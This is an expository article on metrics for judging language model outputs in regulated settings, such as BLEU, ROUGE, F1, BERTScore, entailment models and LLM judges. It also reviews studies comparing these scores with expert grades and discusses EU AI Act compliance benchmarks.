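# Measuring compliance, auditability, explainability and trust in language model outputs

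## What the four properties are and how overlap metrics work

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses one program to score what another has written. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation built many of the common scores to measure how close a machine's text comes to one that a person wrote. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to draft letters, summarise files and answer questions about regulations. For them, closeness to a human text is a small part of what matters. They also need to know whether the output obeys the rules that apply to it (compliance), whether an outsider could check it a year later (auditability), whether the explanation that comes with it is true (explainability), and how far its readers should rely on it (trust).

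### The four properties

An output complies when it, or the decision it states, satisfies an identifiable rule, such as an article of a statute or a clause in a firm's own policy. Calling an output compliant means little without naming the rule, because a single sentence in a letter to a customer can satisfy a disclosure duty and breach a data-protection duty. Complying with a rule also differs from knowing it. A model may answer correctly that a firm has three days to report a transaction, then draft an internal procedure that allows five.

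*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make an audit possible. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed beforehand. For a single output, auditability is how well, and with how much effort, an independent reviewer can check the text and how it was produced. This depends on which records were kept. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists records of the data used, the model version, the output for each input and the decisions of human operators, and adds that such logs create privacy and surveillance risks.

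Traceability, provenance and attribution are narrower terms than auditability. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow links from an output back to the sources, rules and steps behind it. Provenance is the recorded origin of a particular claim, and attribution is the relation between a statement and a source that supports it. None of them makes an output correct. A perfectly documented decision can be unlawful, and the documents allow a reviewer to find that out. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) says that auditability is required but not sufficient for responsible use.

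*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) calls a model interpretable if people can understand it as it stands, as with a decision tree, and explainable if the model or a tool used with it actively produces explanations. Nobody can read a large language model the way they read a decision tree, so its explanations are further outputs, which can themselves be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the income was too low, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, even if the income really was low. *Just AI Governance* requires an explanation to be more than plausible, with enough information for people to verify it and support an objection.

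Trust is a reader's attitude toward a text, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the reader does, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Neither is good in itself. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Measuring it requires knowing which answers were correct.

### Why one score cannot stand for all four

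Trust in an answer can rise without the answer becoming easier to audit. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Self-reported trust rose when citations were present, even random ones, so a trust questionnaire would have scored answers higher for citations that were useless for auditing them. Participants who checked the citations reported lower trust, but they chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust or distrust may have led them to check.

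In the other pairs, too, an output can have one property without the other. For example, a system can give an invented explanation for a lawful decision, or a faithful explanation of an unlawful one. Averaging the scores hides these differences. A system that scores 1.0 on three properties and 0.6 on compliance has a mean of 0.9, which looks fine even though, if the scores are pass rates, two in five outputs break the rule.

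Existing taxonomies also separate properties like these, though they use different terms. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) uses a list of six dimensions of trustworthy AI that separates explainability from accountability, and it derives auditability and traceability from accountability. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts faithfulness and provenance under trustworthiness, and validity, fidelity, diversity and utility under quality.

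Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where tests try to measure things like personality that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains its two classic checks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things should be distinguishable. A "trustworthiness" score that rises with random citations fails the discriminant check if its makers meant it to measure support by evidence.

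For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense. In 61.2%, the benchmark tested a composite of several abilities, and the review recommends measuring each component of such composites separately. Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%.

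### BLEU, ROUGE and token F1

Exact matching works for a multiple-choice letter but not for a sentence, because two good translators will rarely produce the same one. Human graders can handle this variation, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes human judgement as the gold standard for almost all generation tasks. But human grading is slow and expensive, so overlap metrics were used as a cheaper substitute. They compare the machine's text, the candidate, with a human text, the reference, and count the words or word sequences they share. A sequence of *n* words is an *n*-gram, so "must report" is a bigram.

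Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It starts from precision, the share of the candidate's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matched } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

Each *n*-gram in the reference can count as a match only once, so a candidate cannot score by repeating "the". Precision alone would reward very short outputs. For a reference of nine words beginning "The firm must report", the four-word candidate "The firm must report" has perfect precision at every length. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate length *c* and the reference length *r*:

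$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty for the four-word candidate is $e^{1-9/4}$, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.29. The original BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set before dividing. It was designed to rank translation systems over many sentences, where odd wordings tend to average out, so using it to score one sentence already goes beyond its intended purpose.

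ROUGE, which Lin published in 2004, is for summaries. There the natural worry is whether the machine left something out, so ROUGE-N is a recall, with the reference in the denominator:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{matched } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

The ROUGE-L variant replaces the number of matches with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Many software packages now also report ROUGE as a combination of precision and recall, so a "ROUGE-1" score is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which measure it used.

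Token F1 comes from question answering. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, where every answer is a short stretch of the passage. If the two texts share *o* tokens (roughly, words), then

$$P = \frac{o}{|\text{candidate}|}, \qquad R = \frac{o}{|\text{reference}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2o}{|\text{candidate}|+|\text{reference}|}$$

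The SQuAD version ignores word order, punctuation and articles. One of its questions asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the stored answer is "within a cloud". A system that answers "a cloud" gets 0.67 instead of zero, which seems about right. The formula is a sensible way to give partial credit when a system copies a phrase from a text but gets its boundaries slightly wrong.

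### A worked example

Suppose the reference sentence is "The firm must report the transaction within three days." Candidate A adds one word to make "The firm must not report the transaction within three days." Candidate B is "Notify the regulator of it no later than day three", which gives the firm the correct instruction if the context makes clear who must act and what "it" is.

Candidate A has ten words, including all nine in the reference. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 1, and its token F1 is 18/19, or 0.95. The four n-gram precisions for BLEU-4 are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Their product is 0.1875, and the fourth root of that is 0.66. BLEU applies no brevity penalty because A is longer than the reference. Candidate B also has ten words but shares only "the" and "three" with the reference. Its token F1 is 4/19, or 0.21, and its BLEU is zero because it shares no bigram with the reference.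 The table adds two other one-word errors of the kind compliance officers worry about.

| Candidate | Effect on the duty | Token F1 | ROUGE-2 (recall) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "must not" for "must" | Reversed | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| "may" for "must" | Becomes optional | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| "thirty" for "three" | Deadline ten times as long | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B: full paraphrase | Unchanged | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

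These figures include articles and use no smoothing. SQuAD's rules exclude articles, which would give A 0.93 and B 0.13. Smoothing applies small corrections that keep BLEU from being zero when one *n*-gram length has no match, and it would raise B's BLEU slightly above zero. Neither change would alter the order, and the only candidate that keeps the duty intact ranks last in every column.

The wrong deadline also lowers the BLEU score less than the wrong verb does, for a reason unrelated to law. "Thirty" is near the end of the sentence, so fewer three-word and four-word sequences include it.

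*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high ROUGE score guarantees lexical overlap but not factual accuracy, so a summary can score well with a wrong date in it. Adding references could raise Candidate B's BLEU score, since BLEU can accept several and one of them might begin with "Notify", but it would not lower Candidate A's. Comparisons with expert grades provide direct evidence on whether the problem is as bad on ordinary outputs as on sentences built to expose it.

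### Other scores that share the name F1

Every F1 score is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall, but F1 scores differ in what is counted. Papers on regulated uses often report several of them side by side.

In classification, F1 is calculated from labelled items rather than shared words. Suppose 90 of 100 answers comply with a rule and a classifier marks all 100 as compliant. For the class "compliant", its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.95. For the class "non-compliant", its F1 is zero because it found none of the ten violations. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, here 0.47, and is more informative when the rare class matters most. Bean and colleagues used this kind of F1 to check a language model that screened articles for their review. Its decisions to keep or discard articles scored 84% against human labels on a sample of 50.

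Rajpurkar and colleagues call their token score "macro-averaged" F1, but they average it over questions rather than classes. "Macro-F1" in a results table can therefore mean either average, and only the methods section will show which one was used.

Citation F1, or provenance F1, scores which sources an answer cites. If experts have decided that an answer rests on clauses 4, 7 and 12, and the system cites 4, 7, 9 and 15, then two of its four citations are correct and two of the three needed clauses are present. Precision is 0.50, recall 0.67 and F1 0.57. The score doesn't depend on the wording of the answer, so a system can cite exactly the right clauses and misstate all of them. Some benchmarks have no expert list and count a citation as correct when a model classifies it as supporting the sentence, so their F1 measures something different.

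### Comparing meanings instead of words

The obvious repair for Candidate B is to compare meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, gave the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", against which "people like visiting places abroad" scores higher on BLEU than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each token in its context. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the *i*-th reference token and the *j*-th candidate token, a number that is higher the more alike the two are. For a reference of *m* tokens and a candidate of *k* tokens,

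$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The metric pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities to get recall. It does the same in the other direction to get precision, then combines the two into an F1 score. Raw values sit in a narrow band, so researchers usually rescale them against a baseline from randomly paired sentences. Without rescaling, the values are misleading. Leiter and colleagues mention researchers who distrusted the metric because a nonsensical output had scored 0.74, but that may be an ordinary value for a bad text.

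BERTScore helps with paraphrase but much less with Candidate A, probably because each of the nine reference words has an exact match in a nearly identical sentence, and only "not" is unmatched. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) measured the effect on 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, each with one small edit that changes its legal force, such as "may" for "must" or a deleted negation. The edited sentences averaged 0.982 on one version of BERTScore, where an identical sentence scores 1.000 and an unrelated one 0.193. The edits therefore lowered the score by only about 2% of the range between unrelated and identical sentences. The drop was below 4% of that range for all seven embedding-based scores tested.

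Training can teach a metric to detect a particular kind of error it used to miss. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, retrained a small version of BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings of translations, on pairs of negated and paraphrased sentences. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, a negation changed the standard BLEURT-20 score by 0.15 and the new metric's score by 0.93. A replaced number changed the scores by only 0.05 and 0.09, so the new metric would probably still miss the "thirty days" error.

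Compliance work still uses scores of this kind. *COMPASS* (2026), a framework of AI agents whose tasks include compliance and ethics, presents BERTScore as much closer to human judgement than BLEU or ROUGE. That may well be true for general quality, but it does not show whether a rewritten text has kept a duty stated in the original.

### Entailment models, LLM judges and reference-free scoring

An entailment model, or NLI (natural language inference) model, is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether one supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. The order matters. "The firm must report within three days" entails "the firm must report", but the second doesn't entail the first because it lacks the deadline. Baral runs the model in both directions and keeps the lower score. A rewritten clause has probably added something if the original doesn't entail it, and dropped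 something if it doesn't entail the original. On the Quebec sentences, the score was 0.784 for identical pairs, 0.265 for edited pairs and 0.010 for unrelated pairs. The drop from identical to edited pairs was 67% of the range between identical and unrelated pairs, compared with 2% for BERTScore.

The result is less conclusive than it looks. As Baral points out, data sets for training entailment models contain many negations and swapped quantifiers, so the model may have recognised a familiar kind of edit. A compliance metric must also accept Candidate B as well as reject Candidate A, and the test doesn't check this because it includes no harmless paraphrases. A strict two-way check might well reject B, because B mentions a regulator and never names the firm.

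An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually with a scoring guide in the prompt. It can grade almost any criterion that can be put into words, including the four properties here, but its grades depend on the wording. Baral's judge gave identical sentences 10.00 out of ten, unrelated ones 1.06 and legally altered ones 6.69. The last figure is lenient partly because the guide deducts one point per error and a reversed duty counts as a single error. With only a bare instruction, the same model reacted much more strongly to the alterations. With the guide, changing "must" to "may" earned 4.72 and changing "may" to "must" earned 8.02, although both change the law. These figures come from one judge model and one guide, but anyone who reports an LLM judge's grades should publish the prompt with them.

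Both tools also work without a reference answer. Leiter and colleagues call a metric reference-based if it compares the output with a human-written reference, and reference-free if it compares the output directly with the source. In translation, the source is the sentence being translated. In regulated work, it is usually the statute, policy or patient file from which the answer should follow. This source is often the only text available for comparison, because no expert has written an ideal answer to a customer's new question.

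Some errors can be detected only by checking the source. *MedFabric* (2026) builds pairs of medical statements that differ by a single token, such as "with" and "without". Both versions read fluently and stay on topic, so a reader who has only the sentence cannot tell which is true. *MedFabric* also notes that the false version goes undetected if the system has retrieved a passage about a different cohort or threshold. Similarly, an answer about a regulation can follow from the version in force last year but be wrong under the current one.

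## Overlap scores compared with expert grades

An invented sentence can show that BLEU misses a reversed duty, but measuring how well BLEU does on ordinary work requires real outputs. Experts grade the outputs, and researchers score the same outputs with a metric and calculate the correlation between the grades and the scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the grades and scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ compare only how they rank the outputs. All three run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in the grades that a straight-line prediction from the metric accounts for, so an *r* of 0.70 means about half and 0.20 means 4%.

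In studies from 2025 and 2026, BLEU's correlation with expert grades ranges from 0.05 to 0.70. The studies use nearly the same formula, so most of the difference must come from their texts, graders and samples.

### Contracts, patents and insurance policies

Some of the lowest correlations come from contract review. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had legal experts grade a model's answers to questions about contracts on five-point scales for correctness and relevance. One set had roughly 1,000 question-answer pairs on private contracts. The other had 170 answers on contracts from LegalBench, an open benchmark, including 20 faulty answers that the team wrote because the model made so few mistakes. The versions of BLEU and ROUGE correlated with the correctness grades at 0.09 to 0.14 on the private set and 0.14 to 0.20 on LegalBench.

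In the team's own metric, an LLM judge splits each answer into single assertions, tags each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds whatever is missing. The metric reached 0.26 and 0.70 on the same grades without a reference answer. Two off-the-shelf LLM judges stayed between 0.00 and 0.08, so the gain came from the procedure and not simply from using a language model.

Experts usually found more than 90% of the answers fully correct, so the correlations usually depend on only a few wrong answers. The 20 planted errors may explain much of the jump from 0.26 to 0.70. Two experts who graded 150 of the LegalBench answers by hand agreed on correctness in only 77% of cases and on relevance in 53%.

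Overlap metrics were also weak measures of quality in two smaller comparisons. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, had expert-written answers for 32 questions. BLEU correlated with the experts' rubric scores at 0.27, and a version of ROUGE-L at 0.37. In *PatRe* (2026), where models draft the letters that patent examiners and applicants exchange, ROUGE-L had almost no correlation with whether the decision was right (τ = 0.03). Three experts graded some of the drafts, and an LLM judge agreed with their grades better than ROUGE-L did.

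Comparing embeddings instead of words doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models, whose accuracies on 305 multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, but whose BERTScores on 737 free-text answers all fell between 0.699 and 0.717. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B both had a BERTScore of 0.712, although Gemini got 91% of the multiple-choice questions right and Qwen got 67%. Multiple-choice accuracy is not a grade for free-text answers, but a BERTScore range of only 0.018 makes it hard to tell good systems from bad ones.

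In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether a simplified insurance clause keeps its legal meaning. GPT-4 simplified 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, and five law students graded each result from 1 to 10. They first chose a bracket (accurate, imprecise or off-track), then took off a point for every hallucination, omission, inconsistency or confusion. The study tested seven existing metrics, but not BLEU or ROUGE. BERTScore came closest to the students' average grade, at 0.46, but it scored the simplification higher than the students did in 82% of cases, an error that lets bad simplifications through. The new metric, JUDGEBERT, which the team trained on the students' grades, reached 0.74 on held-out clauses. However, the students barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance,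 was 0.10), so their grades are an uncertain target.

### Hospital discharge summaries

A discharge summary records a patient's hospital stay and the next steps in their care. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' summaries of 200 admissions with summaries that a general model and a medical model wrote from the clinical notes. An LLM split every summary into single facts, then checked whether the notes supported each fact and whether it had a match in the other summary.

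Only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' summaries had identifiable support in the notes, compared with 65.4% of the facts in the general model's summaries. The physicians' unsupported facts came from their knowledge of follow-up plans, last-minute decisions and conversations with the patient that the notes did not contain. With only the notes, a model cannot recover such facts and a reviewer cannot trace them.

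Dua and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for supported and unsupported facts. Within each group,

$$\text{Soft IoU} = \frac{M}{|R| + |G| - M}$$

where |*R*| and |*G*| are the numbers of facts in the physician's and the model's summary, and *M* is the number of matches, averaged over the two directions of comparison. For the general model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts and at only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. For BLEU-4 the figures were 0.43 and 0.04. The medical model showed the same pattern (0.42 and 0.21 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 and −0.06 for BLEU-4), and so did two further models.

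The likely reason is that four fifths of the reference consists of unsupported facts, which therefore contain most of the words available for matching. For auditability, this is close to the opposite of what a score should do. A higher ROUGE-L went with closer agreement on statements that nobody could check against the record, and it was a poor measure of how well the model had used the record.

The fact labels are not expert grades, but five clinicians checked samples of them and agreed with 19 of 20 decisions on support and 19 of 20 on matching. This agreement is encouraging, though the samples were small. In 86 of the 200 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the team truncated them. Truncation doesn't explain the result, because the supported share of the physicians' facts was even lower in the other 114 admissions, at 14.3%.

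### German law exams and dental scans

The best evidence for overlap metrics comes from German legal education. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to exam cases. Students write these solutions in a fixed form, naming the norm, defining its elements, applying them to the facts and concluding. For each of 15 cases, the team chose one solution by an unaided person, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing which kind it was. BLEU correlated with their mean grade at 0.70, ROUGE at 0.68 and METEOR, another overlap metric, at 0.72.

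The study's LLM judge did only slightly better, at 0.76. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. BLEU therefore did about as well on these exams as a typical LLM judge does in medicine, but the tasks differ too much for a closer comparison.

BLEU did worse on the rest of the benchmark, where an LLM judge supplied the grades.

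| Texts | Grader | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 solutions to 15 exam cases, by people and models | Blind reviewers | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 180 model solutions to the same cases | LLM judge | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 6,959 model solutions to published exam cases | LLM judge | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 6,365 model answers to short doctrinal questions | LLM judge | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The answer to each short question depends on a yes-or-no decision, and the most common error was getting that decision wrong. Overlap scores are least informative for these questions, which are also the most like a customer's question to a bank ("may I withdraw from this contract?").

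Overlap scores also agreed with expert rankings, to a limited extent, in a study of dental imaging. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the teeth and jaws. Radiologists and treating clinicians ranked its drafts against reports by novice, intermediate and senior radiologists. Rank 1 was the best, so a negative correlation means that the metric agreed with the ranking. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with the clinicians' ranking at −0.53 to −0.56, and less strongly with the radiologists' ranking, at −0.34 to −0.39. The metrics also correlated more strongly with the number of omissions (−0.45 to −0.48) than with the number of incorrect entries (−0.32 to −0.36). This makes sense, since a missing finding removes words that a metric would have matched, while a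 wrong tooth number changes only one. Wu and colleagues call the link between such metrics and clinician-rated quality relatively weak.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU outside regulated work, on answers to general instructions. It reports that BLEU was competitive with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, at agreeing with people's judgments. The references came from language models, and adding more references improved the agreement. However, the people were judging which answers they preferred, not checking legal or clinical claims.

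### Why the results differ

In the German study, the reviewers graded with a rubric tied to the same reference solution that BLEU used. Nagl and colleagues point out that some correlation is therefore expected for any valid grader. A student who reaches a defensible result by another route could lose points with both, which would raise the correlation even though both scores were wrong. German exam style also raises the correlation, because strong solutions cite the same sections and use the same formulas as the reference. The contract experts judged whether an answer was correct and relevant, which leaves more room for a good answer in different words.

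Length can also raise both the grade and the overlap score, because a longer exam solution can address more issues and shares more phrases with a long reference. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the association between the two weakened but did not disappear. A response can also cover an issue but get it wrong. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), models wrote long professional documents that addressed more than 67% of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model's F1 for agreement with the reference on those items was only 26.8%.

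Pooling texts of very unequal quality can greatly raise a correlation. Beauchemin and colleagues added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated sentences to their insurance clauses, so that these easy cases made up two thirds of the data. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, but its typical error also grew, from 3.6 to 5.1 points on the ten-point scale. Both could rise together because correlation does not measure whether the scores are too high overall.

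The dental study also pools reports of very different quality. Novices' reports averaged 0.07 on BLEU-4 and seniors' 0.36, and any metric that separates these two groups will look good. BLEU-4 can still misrank reports of similar quality. The system's drafts scored higher than the intermediate radiologists' reports (0.30 against 0.23), yet radiologists rated the intermediates' reports as more clinically useful. In the German data, BLEU's correlation with the LLM judge was 0.35 among unaided human solutions and 0.27 among AI-assisted ones, far below the 0.70 for the 45 mixed solutions. The two lower correlations also involve a different grader and more solutions, so pooling probably explains only part of the difference.

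The choice of source text can change BLEU scores even when expert grades barely differ. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts in ancient Greek marked every error in 60 machine translations of the physician Galen, half from a work with existing English translations and half from one without. BLEU-4 correlated with their quality score at 0.45 overall. BLEU-4 scores were 49% lower on the untranslated work. After the team set aside three difficult passages, they were 47% lower, although the experts' scores for the two works differed by only about two points out of 100. One probable cause is that the first work had several reference translations to match. A firm that compares BLEU scores between two kinds of letter could likewise mistake a difference in BLEU for a difference in quality.

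### How a high correlation can hide a reversed duty

In the Galen study, the pass rate also depended on whether a single critical error was enough to fail a translation. The quality score starts at 100 and subtracts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one, with the total penalty divided by the passage's length in hundreds of words. In a passage of 300 words, a single critical error therefore removes about 8 points and leaves 92, above the pass mark of 87. The team then applied a second rule under which any critical error meant failure. This lowered the pass rate for the same outputs from 96.7% to 86.7% on the work with existing translations, and from 63.3% to 43.3% on the other. A metric could closely match the quality score and still not predict which translations fail under the second rule.

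The same holds for a metric that cannot see the critical error at all. Suppose its correlation with expert grades is $r_0$ on letters without such errors. Now a reversed duty appears in a share *p* of the letters, whatever their metric score. The metric doesn't react, and the experts lower the grade by *d* standard deviations. The covariance between metric and grade stays the same while the grades spread out, which gives

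$$r = \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

With $r_0 = 0.70$ and one letter in twenty affected, *r* is 0.64 for a drop of two standard deviations and 0.59 for a drop of three. The metric would still outperform most of the overlap scores in these studies, even though it missed every reversed duty. Critical errors are rare, so they have little effect on a correlation unless the grader penalizes them very heavily.

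A correlation can show that a metric's scores track those of a particular group of graders, on a particular mix of texts, for the quality they graded. To learn whether the metric catches reversed duties, a firm needs to test it on texts in which experts have found or planted such errors and on correct paraphrases, then count how many of each it flags.

### Where overlap metrics are still useful

Overlap metrics remain reasonable for rough comparisons between systems that clearly differ in quality. In the German study, the rankings of the 12 models by ROUGE and BLEU on the 15 exam cases correlated with the LLM judge's ranking at 0.88 and 0.69, respectively. These models differed widely, with average judge scores from 38 to 69 out of 100. In *EuroExec*, which compared frontier models, the modest correlation on single answers did not carry over to the ranking of the models.

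Overlap scores are also an easy way to spot possible problems. If a hospital or insurer produces documents in a stable house style and keeps a fixed set of approved references, a sudden drop in ROUGE after a model update is a good reason to check the new outputs. The dental results suggest that omissions would be the most likely problem. A steady score does not rule out errors, because ROUGE could stay steady even if every letter gave a wrong deadline.

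Some rules prescribe exact wording, such as a statutory warning that a lender must print in full. Comparing words is the right test of compliance with these rules, but the comparison should be exact, because a missing "not" barely changes an overlap score.

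## Benchmarks built from legal duties, and who grades them

The experts in those comparisons mostly judged how good a text was, whereas a compliance test has to start from a particular rule. Several research teams have taken rules from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applicants or sort job candidates. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it.

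### What the AI Act requires

Articles 12 and 13 bear directly on auditability and explanation. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the deployer can spot risks and monitor how it operates. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's accuracy and limits.

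Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only decisions based on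 listed high-risk systems, so it too will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

A text can show only part of what these articles require:

| Article | Who owes the duty | What a text can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Whether the documentation describes suitable logs | Whether the system writes them |
| 13, transparency to deployers | Provider | Whether the instructions contain the required information | Whether deployers can interpret the output in practice |
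| 86, explanation of decisions | Deployer | Whether an explanation is clear and covers the main elements | Whether it is true, and whether everyone who asks gets one |

Only Article 86 leads to a text about a particular decision, and even there the duty falls on the organisation. A bank that writes excellent explanations but ignores half the requests for them is in breach, and scoring its letters would not reveal this.

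A provider may have to document a benchmark score even if the score cannot establish whether the system complies. Articles 9 and 11 require continuous risk assessment and technical documentation, and *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) takes this to include evaluation metrics and their results.

### From an article to a test

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the first comprehensive attempt to turn the Act into tests for language models. They collected the legal requirements for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, and tagged each with the category it applies to. They then restated the requirements in AI researchers' terms, looked for existing benchmarks that measured them, and tested 12 models on the resulting suite.

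Robustness is an example of such a translation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust. One technical reading is that a model should give the same answer when a user rewords a question. A test can then put each question to the model in several wordings and report the share of answers that stay the same. Each step narrows the duty, because the technical reading is one of several and the test covers only the rewordings its makers thought of. A score of 0.9 describes the model's behaviour on those rewordings, although a report will list it under Article 15.

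Other duties are hard to translate into benchmarks. The Act's principles call for "appropriate traceability and explainability". Guldimann and colleagues concluded that researchers lacked suitable tools for measuring explainability, and that "appropriate" does not specify how much is enough. More precise metrics would solve only the first problem. Guldimann and colleagues add that legislators leave such terms open on purpose, to give judges discretion.

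In the tests the team could run, smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all models did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Some of the benchmarks, including those for privacy, were too simple and brittle to give conclusive results. Newer models have replaced the 12 in the study, so its mapping from articles to requirements is now more useful than its scores.

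More recent proposals would require finer detail than COMPL-AI's aggregate scores provide. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that a single compliance score is too coarse to act on because it doesn't show what to fix. For a breach of Article 10, which regulates training data, they want the result to identify at least the faulty dataset and the provision it violates.

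### Lists of what an answer must and must not contain

One way to get that detail is to attach a checklist to each question. *EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its checklists on 13 Chinese and European laws, regulations and ethical guidelines. Experts broke the texts into obligations, prohibitions and risks, which the team linked in a graph. Language models generated test questions from the graph, and legal experts corrected them over several rounds. Many of the 4,435 final questions disguise an unlawful request as an ordinary business task.

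Each question has a list of *m* points that the answer must include and *n* things that it must not do. If an answer covers *c* of the required points and commits *v* of the prohibited acts, its score is

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \left[\,0.6\,\frac{c}{m} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{v}{n}\right)\right]$$

In one question, a user wants to automate a process that lowers people's scores based on their previous salary band. The answer must say that salary must not serve as a hidden proxy for protected traits, that the criteria must be relevant, explainable and tested for unequal effects, and that people must keep access to human review and appeal. An answer that refuses because of the hidden proxy and adds nothing else scores 60, because it covers one of these three points and breaks no prohibition.

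An empty response would score 40 because it breaks no prohibition. Ten of the 24 models the team tested scored below 40 overall, so they would have done better by returning nothing. This is defensible, since an empty response does less harm than a working plan for discrimination. But it means that a model can score 45 by avoiding most violations while saying almost nothing useful about the law. The two parts of the score therefore need to be reported separately, and the team publishes both.

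The separate figures also help to interpret the comparison with people. Three legal experts answered a 2% sample of the questions and averaged 72.8, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the full set. The experts never committed a prohibited act, so every point they lost was for coverage, which was only 54.6%. Zhang and colleagues had asked them to explain briefly any risk they identified. On the questions about social values, the experts covered exactly one third of the required points, the same share they would have covered by only naming the risk. Their lower scores may therefore reflect their instructions more than their knowledge of the law.

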